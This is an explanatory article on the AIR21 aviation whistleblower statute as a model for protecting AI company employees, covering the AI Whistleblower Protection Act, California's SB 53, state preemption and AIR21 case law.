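# AIR21 as a model for statutory whistleblower protection of AI company employees

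## AIR21 and the law that protects AI employees today

AIR21 is the United States law that forbids airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors from punishing workers who report violations of aviation safety rules. Its full name is the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century. The act is a large aviation funding statute from 2000, but lawyers mostly use "AIR21" to mean its whistleblower provision, 49 U.S.C. 42121. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AI WPA), which has not passed. It would protect people who work on artificial intelligence and handle their complaints through the procedure that AIR21 created. Since January 2026, California law has protected some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power.

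One difficulty with applying AIR21's approach to AI companies is that a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous often has no rule to cite. An airline mechanic can usually identify the rule her employer broke, because extensive federal safety rules govern her work.

### Dismissal at will, and the exceptions

A private employer in the United States may generally dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none. This rule, called at-will employment, is the default in every state except Montana. A contract or union agreement can override it, and statutes forbid dismissal for particular reasons, such as race, union membership or whistleblowing.

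Congress has never passed a general whistleblower protection law for the private sector. It has passed laws for particular industries, often after a disaster. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the financial crisis of 2008. A worker whose industry has no such law relies on state law, which varies a good deal.

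These statutes share three concepts. Suppose a mechanic sees her supervisor sign for an engine inspection that, as far as she can tell, nobody carried out. She tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and two weeks later the airline fires her. Her report is protected activity, meaning a report, testimony or refusal that the law forbids an employer to punish. The firing is an adverse action, which also includes demotion and any other treatment that might deter a reasonable worker from speaking up. A move to permanent night shifts could count.

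She must also reasonably believe that the airline broke a rule. This means that she actually holds the belief and that a person with the same training and experience could share it. She does not need to be right, so the law still protects her if the records later show that a colleague did the inspection on an earlier shift, unless she knew that all along.

Whistleblower laws differ more in what the report must be about. Under AIR21's violation test, the mechanic's information must relate to an actual or alleged violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on air carrier safety. A danger test would protect her report of a sufficiently serious hazard even if no one had broken a rule.

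### AIR21 and its two agencies

President Clinton signed AIR21 on April 5, 2000. Nuclear plant workers had had federal whistleblower protection since 1978 and truck drivers since 1982, but until AIR21 no comparable federal statute covered the people who flew and repaired airliners. The whistleblower section was one short part of the bill, and Congress had strong separate reasons to pass the rest, which funded the FAA and the nation's airports.

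According to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* page, the FAA investigates only the alleged safety violation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, investigates the retaliation and rules on it. Because reasonable belief is enough, the mechanic can win her case against the airline for firing her even if the FAA finds no violation involving the engine. Congress widened the range of covered employers in 2020, and the law now applies to airlines, aircraft and component manufacturers, and their contractors and subcontractors.

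Congress reused AIR21's complaint procedure for reports of corporate fraud in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend it to AI workers, who would complain to the Secretary of Labor under the "rules and procedures" of section 42121(b), including its burdens of proof. The bill would go beyond AIR21's violation test by also protecting a report that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

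Under AIR21, the Department of Labor must notify both the employer and the FAA when it receives a complaint, so the safety regulator learns of the allegation even if the worker never contacted it. The AI WPA would instead require notice to each person named in the complaint, including the employer. It does not substitute another safety agency for the FAA, since no federal agency certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft. AIR21's employment protections can be extended to AI workers by cross-reference, but there is not yet an AI regulator to fill the FAA's safety role.

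### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The demand for an AI whistleblower statute came out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose vested equity. According to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the provisions.

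A few weeks later, in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They objected to confidentiality agreements and pointed out a gap in the law that an apology from OpenAI could not fix. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, they wrote, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

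The two complaints call for different remedies. A statute that voids gag clauses can still leave an employee exposed if what she reports is lawful, and one that protects reports of lawful dangers can still leave her too afraid of a contract suit to make them. The AI WPA's sponsors raise the first complaint in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), which blames restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for a chilling effect on disclosures to the government. Their bill addresses both complaints through a bar on contractual waivers and its danger test.

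California employees already had some protection in 2024. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which is still in force, forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who discloses information to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in an unlawful act. Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53, called it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. Like AIR21, it applies only to actual or suspected violations of law, but it covers far more than aviation rules.

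Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical to show where that leaves an employee. A company trains a leading model, and a routine internal evaluation finds that users can jailbreak it (use prompts to bypass its safeguards) and have it plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators expect such attacks to do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misrepresents the test results and releases the model. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her.

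After a disaster, a prosecutor might stretch a broad criminal statute to cover what the company did. Before one, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, so the employee's protection is just as uncertain. The reasonable belief standard helps her less than it helps the mechanic because it forgives a mistake about whether a violation took place, and in her case there may be no rule for the company to have violated.

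### Where the bills and laws stood in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI WPA as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with Coons and four other senators. The six sponsors were split evenly between the parties. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), and it went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold judged the legislation as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had enthusiastic support in both parties and little opposition from industry. Later, 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower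 Protection Act*.

In late September 2026, Grassley sought to pass the bill by unanimous consent before the recess, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Under that procedure, one senator's objection is enough to stop a bill, as happened that month to a data center measure described in CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The Legal 500 article names no objector and gives no outcome. Grassley's effort very probably failed, since the article calls it an attempt and describes the bill as still pending on November 5, but that is an inference from a single article.

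Grassley and Coons have also tried to attach the text to a larger bill, as was done with AIR21's. In June 2026 they filed a nearly identical version as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress reliably passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. (They credit the amendment with adding contractors, but S. 1792 covered independent contractors from the start.) At the start of December, the amendment's adoption was still unconfirmed and negotiations over the defense bill were still open. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe lawmakers circulating chip export language for the final text.

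The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses with it. Unless Congress enacts the AI WPA's language in the defense bill before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the AI WPA under a new number and start again in committee, in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

The states have got further:

- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its whistleblower sections sit in the Labor Code and supplement section 1102.5. They reach some dangers that break no law, if the danger is catastrophic in scale.
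- **New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 is the state's frontier safety measure. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a bill with Obernolte that would displace state frontier laws, and in September 2026 her office listed Illinois with California and New York among the states it would affect, as Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

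### Whether federal law would displace the state protections

Congress can preempt state law by passing a federal statute that displaces state rules on the same subject. The Trump administration has wanted this for AI for some time. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the president signed an executive order that month directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the White House can also press legislators to reject a bill. In February 2026 it wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader opposing a frontier AI bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House called the bill "unfixable," and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

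On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety duties for the largest developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills along committee lines, and the safety duties became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23.

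The transparency and incident-reporting provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) do not ban retaliation, though one would expect to find a ban there. This may be because the bill is split by committee, and the House sends employment matters to Education and Workforce, where H.R. 3460 is already pending. The provisions would require the Commerce Department to provide a confidential channel for any member of the public, including an employee, to report a "critical safety incident," such as stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model.

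An employee would get less from it than the name suggests. The new under secretary for AI security would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. The public channel takes reports of incidents, and a separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk is open only to large developers, so an employee who sees a hazard before it causes harm often could use neither. Confidentiality would protect her only until her employer worked out who wrote the report.

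The same bill would help her less directly, by making more conduct illegal. A large developer would have to follow its own published safety framework, and no frontier developer could knowingly misstate its risk assessments in the report that must accompany a new model. If the company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical included its false account of the tests in that report, it would probably be breaking federal law. A California employee could point to the violation under section 1102.5. An employee in a state without such a statute could report the violation but would still have no federal protection for doing so.

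According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A state ban on punishing employees is none of these, and section 1102.5, which applies to every industry, looks safe. SB 53 is more exposed because it protects, among other things, reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself. If the Act voided the developer's duties under SB 53, there would be few such violations left to report. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which a company could argue is a form of incident reporting. Trahan's office has said that the three states' frontier safety laws would be "federalized", without distinguishing their labor provisions from the rest. A sentence in the bill preserving state employment law would resolve whether these protections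 survive.

Supporters of preemption want one standard. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, praised its uniform rules as an alternative to fifty state regimes. Senate negotiators, including Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, were working toward something similar, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

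The House bill has moved little further. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. That would be much better for state whistleblower sections, because a federal act that doesn't ban retaliation could hardly be stricter on retaliation than they are. Obernolte, who is also the House sponsor of the AI WPA, had not agreed to the change.

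## Which employers and workers are covered

A whistleblower law protects a worker only if it covers her employer and her job, whatever she reported. For its first twenty years, AIR21 clearly covered mechanics who serviced airliners but did not clearly cover the engineers who designed them. Congress amended the law in 2020 to close this gap. The AI WPA would avoid a similar gap by covering almost every employer in the country. California's SB 53 is more limited because it reserves its broadest protection for employees with particular duties.

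### Airlines and their contractors, 2000 to 2020

AIR21 originally covered any "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier," according to an older edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2012) defined an air carrier as a U.S. citizen (a term that includes companies) that undertook to provide air transportation, and a contractor as a company that performed "safety-sensitive functions by contract for an air carrier."

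Firms that cleaned an airline's offices were contractors but did no safety-sensitive work, so AIR21 did not protect their employees. AIN's *Torqued* (2019), a column in an aviation trade publication, also concluded that AIR21 did not cover every employee of every airline contractor.

Congress never defined "safety-sensitive functions," and the Department of Labor's regulations don't either. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2026) recommends starting from the list in the FAA's drug and alcohol testing rules, which includes the duties of pilots, flight attendants, flight instructors, dispatchers, maintenance workers, security screeners and air traffic controllers. A repair station easily qualifies. In a 2011 case before a Department of Labor judge, the employer was a repair facility at San Bernardino International Airport that did aircraft maintenance and airworthiness testing under contract.

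The list does not include designing or building aircraft. The FAA (2006) confirmed this in a legal interpretation after the engine maker Pratt & Whitney asked whether the testing rules covered subcontractors who fabricate parts for repairs. The FAA said the rules did not cover them because such workers "are not repairing anything" (quoted by ARSA, the trade association for repair stations).

So if an aircraft manufacturer fired an engineer for reporting a design defect, she had to show that the company did safety-sensitive work for an airline by contract, perhaps by maintaining the aircraft it had sold. If it did no such work, AIR21 did not protect her, however strong her report was.

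Some manufacturers' employees were still covered. OSHA describes a ruling on a company that made aircraft parts under a Parts Manufacturer Approval, an FAA license to produce replacement parts. The ruling treated the company as a contractor performing safety-sensitive functions for airlines, because the FAA regulated its operations extensively and its airline customers' safety depended on its compliance. That reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a company that builds whole aircraft.

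An employee of Bombardier, the Canadian aircraft maker, alleged that the company had fired him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft tested in Wichita, Kansas. OSHA dismissed his complaint because Bombardier was not an air carrier, according to a U.S. Department of Labor case digest (2021). He took the case to an administrative law judge, who refused to rule for Bombardier without a hearing, and Bombardier sued in federal court to stop the department from exercising jurisdiction over it. The administrative case has a 2014 docket number, and in November 2015 the parties were still litigating whether AIR21 applied.

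### What section 118 changed

AIR21 now covers certificate holders, meaning companies with an FAA certificate to design, build or operate aircraft, and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Congress replaced the law's earlier list of employers in section 118 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (bill text, U.S. Congress, 2020), which it passed in December 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed.

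The current U.S. Code identifies the certificates by section number. Section 44705 certificates authorize airlines and charter operators to fly. Section 44704 certificates approve an aircraft's design, a major change to that design, the manufacture of copies, or the fitness of an individual aircraft to fly. Congress also widened the definition of a contractor to include anyone who performs safety-sensitive functions "related to the design or production" of an aircraft or component by contract for a section 44704 certificate holder. Engineers at Boeing, or at a firm that designs flight controls for Boeing, therefore no longer need an airline contract to be covered.

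AIR21 does not limit protection by job. OSHA reads it as covering anyone who works, used to work, or has applied to work for a covered company, and anyone whose employment the company could affect. An accountant at an airline who finds falsified maintenance invoices has the same protection as a pilot.

Congress did not define the new terms "subcontractor" and "supplier," and OSHA knows of no court that has. OSHA believes that a subcontractor, like a contractor, must perform safety-sensitive functions, and that there can be several layers of subcontractors. For "supplier" it offers only a dictionary definition. The statute attaches no safety condition to suppliers, so on a literal reading it covers a company that sells coffee to an airline. This probably does little harm, since an employee of the coffee company would still need a violation of aviation safety rules to report.

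A worker may also have trouble finding out whether her employer holds a certificate. The government publishes lists of certified airlines and charter operators, but OSHA says there is no public database of section 44704 certificate holders. The FAA can check its records and tell OSHA whether an employer holds one.

AIR21's coverage of workers outside the United States is unsettled. OSHA tells its investigators not to assume that a worker abroad is unprotected, and notes that a foreign company can be a contractor or subcontractor. An airline employee based in the United States does not lose protection by raising a safety concern during an international flight. But a judge rejected a claim by a Chinese national who worked in China for an American company's Chinese subsidiary. He had lost his job after raising concerns about a Chinese subcontractor's aircraft parts. U.S. airlines allegedly used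 the parts, but the judge found too little connection to the United States. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board upheld the judge's decision, as Zuckerman Law's *ARB Narrows Extraterritorial Application of Airline Safety Whistleblower Protection Law* describes.

This could matter a good deal for AI companies because several employ researchers in London and other foreign cities. The AI WPA has no provision on workers abroad, and American courts generally presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

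### Almost any employer under the AI WPA

No agency licenses AI developers, so the AI WPA could not have copied AIR21's reliance on certificates. The U.S. Senate text instead defines an employer as any person "engaged in commerce or an industry or activity affecting commerce" who pays a covered individual for work. Covered individuals include employees and independent contractors, both current and former.

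The definition has no threshold for revenue, headcount or computing power, and the employer need not develop AI. A hospital technician who reports that her managers are ignoring dangerous errors by a diagnostic model would be covered on the same terms as a researcher at OpenAI. The bill instead limits coverage by subject matter, protecting only reports that concern AI.

The bill is narrower than AIR21 in its coverage of job applicants. If a company rejects an applicant because she reported her last employer, the company is probably not her "employer" under the bill, because it has never paid her. She could bring a claim against her former employer if it had blacklisted her, which the bill forbids, but she would have to show that the former employer caused the rejection.

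### SB 53 and the employees it covers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, whether or not they are large.

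It isn't always obvious which companies SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. Yet Winshell's investigation *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), published a month earlier, described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. The count has probably grown since, as companies have trained larger models. Developers often keep the size of their training runs private, so an employee may not know whether her employer meets the threshold, and she has no equivalent of the FAA's certificate records to check.

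Coverage under SB 53 also depends on the worker's duties. A "covered employee" is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and unauthorized access to model weights that leads to injury or property loss. The law protects only covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Everyone else at the company must rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects them when they report violations of SB 53.

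The Institute for Law & AI describes two readings of this definition. The broad reading covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, because such work reduces the risk that someone will steal the model weights, and it could include a substantial share of a company's staff. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks.

SB 53 is to be construed liberally by its own terms, which favors the broad reading, but its drafting history favors the narrow one. According to Winshell's article in the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. Amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, restricted the protection to employees with safety responsibilities.

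The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis dated September 11, 2025, lists several changes made to address opposition. One removed contractors, and another raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in talks on the bill. Asked later who had wanted the whistleblower changes and why, Wiener said he could not recall the details.

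Leaving contractors out matters because frontier companies frequently use them for safety testing, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A contractor who works full time for one company might still persuade a court that she is legally an employee. This is easier in California, where the Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing whistleblower law to protect AI workers. That law applies to employers in every industry and covers contractors as well as employees. Illinois also has a whistleblower statute for employees in every industry, but it is unclear whether SB 315 protects anyone other than employees.

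### Four workers at one developer

Suppose four people believe that a California frontier developer has badly understated a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One is a safety researcher on the developer's staff, and another is an infrastructure engineer who keeps its computing clusters running. The third is a contract red-teamer, who attacks models to find ways around their safeguards. The fourth works for an outside organization that evaluates the model before release. Each reports the problem to a government agency and loses her work as a result.

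The table shows whether each law would apply to her, leaving aside whether it protects what she reported. The AIR21 column treats the developer as if it held an FAA certificate.

| Worker | AIR21's approach | AI WPA | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Infrastructure engineer | Covered | Covered | Depends on her duties |
| Contracted red-teamer | Covered if red-teaming is safety-sensitive | Covered against whoever pays her | Not covered unless she is legally an employee |
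| Outside evaluator's employee | Probably covered against both organizations | Covered against the evaluator only | Probably not covered |

Whether California's law covers the infrastructure engineer could depend on a detail of her job description. She has a good argument that she addresses the risk of a critical safety incident if she controls access to the servers that hold the model's weights, but probably not if she only schedules computing jobs. Even in that role, she might be the first to notice that the developer had skipped a test it claimed to have run.

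The red-teamer's protection depends mostly on the form of her contract. The AI WPA protects her against the developer if it pays her directly. If she works through a staffing firm, the firm is her employer, and the developer could end her assignment without clearly meeting the bill's definition of an employer. AIR21's approach would cover the staffing firm as a contractor if red-teaming counted as safety-sensitive, which it surely should.

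### Outside evaluators

Employees of outside evaluators face the largest gap in coverage under the AI WPA. Outside evaluators may see that a company has reported its test results selectively or structured a test in a way that understated what the model could do, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA). These evaluators often work under an unpaid partnership between their organization and the developer, so the developer is neither their employer nor their client in the ordinary sense.

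An evaluation organization that pays its staff is an employer under the bill, so it could not fire a researcher for reporting an AI developer to a regulator. But the developer could threaten to withdraw the organization's access to its models unless the researcher left the project. If the organization gave in, perhaps to save its other work, she would have a claim against it but not against the developer. The bill also might not protect her if she first raised the problem with the developer's safety staff, because it covers internal reports only to people at her own employer.

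AIWI and CARMA would replace "covered individual" with "covered person" and include anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. "Person" would include organizations as well as people. AIWI and CARMA would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence the covered person's work for the developer under a written contract, paid or unpaid. An evaluator could sue directly in federal court if a Labor Department complaint did not suit her case.

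The argument for extending protection beyond the organization where the misconduct happened rests partly on 41 U.S.C. 4712, which protects employees of federal contractors, and on *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection to employees of a public company's contractors. Both support the general idea, but they concern contractors that retaliate against their own employees, which the AI WPA already covers.

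AIR21 offers a closer precedent. In December 2023 the Administrative Review Board held that the law does not require an employment relationship between the whistleblower and the company that retaliates. The whistleblower in that case worked for a contractor, STS, on Frontier Airlines aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, an STS official told him he was tired of hearing his name and fired him the next day with two Frontier staff in the room. A judge had earlier released Frontier from the case because it did not employ him.

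This rule would not apply under the AI WPA, because the bill's definition of an employer would cover the developer only if it were paying the evaluator. If Congress wants the Frontier result for AI evaluators, it will have to add the rule to the bill.

SB 53 leaves slightly more room to argue that outside evaluators are covered. It forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against "a covered employee," which it defines as an employee with certain responsibilities, without saying that the developer must be the employer. Read literally, that includes an evaluator who tests models for catastrophic risks. But the Assembly committee described the bill as protecting "employees of frontier model developers," and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that it gives evaluators no protection, so an evaluator would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

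AIWI and CARMA's wording would cover some business customers as well as evaluators, because developers often give customers early access to unreleased models under written agreements. A developer that ended a customer's preview after a complaint could face a whistleblower claim. A definition limited to people who test or audit a model for safety would avoid most of this problem.

### The argument for covering fewer people

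Some supporters of whistleblower protection still prefer to cover a narrow class of workers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify, the number who might use the protections unfairly "goes really high." He said his group took seriously developers' fears for their trade secrets and their worry about whistleblowers dragging them into public or private disputes. The Institute for Law & AI is mostly critical of the restriction but sees one advantage: the people responsible for preventing critical incidents are likely to be the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed.

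SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to the press. Covering more employees would mainly increase the number who could safely report to those recipients, which weakens the concern about secrets. The law already limits poorly informed reports by requiring reasonable cause for the belief. An engineer who misunderstood a test she knew nothing about would have trouble meeting that standard.

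Covering only a narrow class of workers also invites disputes over who belongs to it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that SB 53's qualifications will make litigation expensive and prolonged, and the Bombardier case suggests that this is right. An employer can contest what an engineer's job was before a court considers whether she was punished for her report. An employee deciding whether to speak up would have to guess whether she was covered, and it would often be safer for her to keep quiet.

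## How AIR21 ties protection to a violation of aviation safety rules

An aviation worker with a covered employer can still lose her case if her report falls outside the subjects AIR21 protects. The statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, protects information "relating to any violation or alleged violation" of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on aviation safety. The Department of Labor interprets this language broadly. It also covers more reports than one might expect, because a few very broad safety duties make many hazards violations. AI companies have hardly any such duties under federal law, so the same language would protect their employees much less.

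### The words of the statute

AIR21 protects a worker who gives this information to her employer or the federal government, or who starts, testifies in or assists in a proceeding about a violation. She can ask someone else, such as a union representative, to make the report for her. If her employer learns that she is about to call the FAA and fires her first, she has the same protection as if she had called.

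The rule at issue can come from several sources. Regulations are the easiest to find because most are in title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. OSHA gives its investigators a list of the dozen parts of that title that matter most often in AIR21 cases. These parts cover subjects including aircraft design certification, maintenance, pilots' qualifications and health, crew rest, and drug testing.

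An FAA order can be a command to a particular company or about a particular type of aircraft, such as a grounding. The FAA also calls the written instructions it gives its own inspectors "orders." AIR21 does not specify whether it covers both kinds, so a worker is safer relying on the regulation underlying an instruction than on the instruction itself.

"Standard" is probably the most useful of the three words to a worker, because it can include documents that her own company wrote. The FAA's examples are approved training programs, manuals that it has accepted or approved, and approved exemptions and waivers. Suppose an airline's accepted maintenance manual requires mechanics to count their tools before they close up an engine, and a supervisor tells them to stop because it takes too long. A mechanic who reports this can rely on the manual, even if no federal regulation mentions counting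 tools.

The last category is other federal law on aviation safety. Before the 2020 amendments, this category covered only air carrier safety. OSHA reads the clause's final words, "any other law of the United States," to mean laws on aviation safety, although in isolation they could include laws unrelated to aircraft. Under OSHA's reading, a pilot who reports that her airline is cheating on its taxes needs a different whistleblower law.

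The words around these categories widen them. The information need only be "relating to" a violation, so it doesn't have to prove one. A mechanic who hands over an invoice that helps expose an improper repair is protected, even though the invoice itself is lawful. The violation also need not have happened, because the statute covers an "alleged" violation.

AIR21 covers reports of "any" violation, however minor, so it protects a mechanic who reports a missing signature on a required maintenance form, even if the repair was perfect. It does not protect her for reporting a hazard, even a deadly one, if it neither breaks a rule nor appears to.

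### How the Department of Labor loosens the test

A worker's belief can be reasonable even if he is wrong about the rules or the facts, but experience can make a mistake harder to defend. For example, a senior inspector who misremembers a rule he applies every week will have more trouble showing that his belief was reasonable than a baggage handler who makes the same mistake.

According to OSHA, the violation can also be one that has not happened yet, provided that the worker reasonably believes it is likely to occur. For example, a dispatcher who sees that tomorrow's schedule will leave a crew short of the required rest can report it before the crew flies.

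The employee also does not have to name the rule, but she does have to describe a practice, condition, directive or event specifically enough for her employer or the government to investigate it. "Maintenance has gone downhill since the merger" would probably fail, because nobody would know where to look. "The night shift is signing off brake inspections without removing the wheels" should be enough, even if the mechanic who says it has never read the regulation.

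The test is looser still for witnesses. Under OSHA's worksheet, investigators consider whether a worker had a reasonable belief only if the worker provided information or started a proceeding, not if the worker testified or assisted. An employee whom the FAA calls to give evidence about her airline's records could therefore be protected even if she thinks the airline did nothing wrong. The worksheet is guidance and does not bind the department's judges, but it is consistent with the statute, which protects testimony whatever the witness believes.

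### Refusing to fly

AIR21 doesn't mention refusing to work, but the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board has held that it protects employees who refuse assignments that they reasonably believe would cause them to violate aviation safety rules. Otherwise, an airline could fire a pilot for refusing an illegal flight, even though the law would protect the pilot for complaining about it.

OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*, a 2023 fact sheet, describes a protected refusal as one where the work would cause "you" to commit the violation. This makes the protection for refusals narrower than the protection for reports. A baggage handler who thinks the pilots are too tired to fly can report it, but her position is weaker if she refuses to load the aircraft, because loading bags would not make her violate any rule.

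Pilots have the strongest claims, since FAA regulations give the pilot in command full authority over the aircraft and responsibility for deciding whether it is fit to fly. In one case that OSHA describes, a crew member from an earlier flight gave a pilot information suggesting that his airplane had been through severe turbulence. The pilot recorded his suspicion in the logbook, which made an inspection mandatory, and refused to fly until the airline carried one out. AIR21 protected him because his belief was reasonable, even though he had not been on the earlier flight and couldn't know how bad the turbulence was.

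In another of OSHA's examples, a pilot refused to authorize a flight because he reasonably believed that he and his crew would be too fatigued to fly safely. FAA rules set minimum rest periods, but pilots who have had the required rest can still be too tired to fly, in which case they have a duty not to. A pilot's judgment about their own condition can therefore determine whether a flight would be lawful.

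### The exception for deliberate violations

AIR21 does not protect an employee who "deliberately causes a violation" of an aviation safety requirement without direction from the employer. A mechanic who skips inspections to go home early cannot protect his job by reporting that he skipped them. If his supervisor told him to skip them, the exception does not apply, and he is still protected if he reports what they both did.

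The employer's direction can be implied. A supervisor who assigns ten hours of inspections to an eight-hour shift and praises whoever finishes has arguably directed the mechanics to cut corners. The employer must raise the exception as a defense. OSHA says the evidence must show that the employee knew he was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded whether he was.

This limit is sensible because the people who know most about a violation have often taken part in it, and a broader exception would silence them. The exception applies to employees of certificate holders, contractors and subcontractors. Congress probably left out employees of suppliers by mistake, since the ban on retaliation includes suppliers.

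### Disputes at the edge of the test

Even in aviation, the parties can spend years arguing over whether a report concerned a violation. In *Mazenko v. Pegasus Aircraft Management*, summarized by the U.S. Department of Labor, a pilot told his company's chief operating officer that its Gulfstream G650 business jet lacked two letters of authorization. One concerned the list of equipment that may be out of service during flight, and the other concerned ADS-B, a system aircraft use to broadcast their position. The pilot believed that foreign authorities or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, required both letters. The company later dismissed him.

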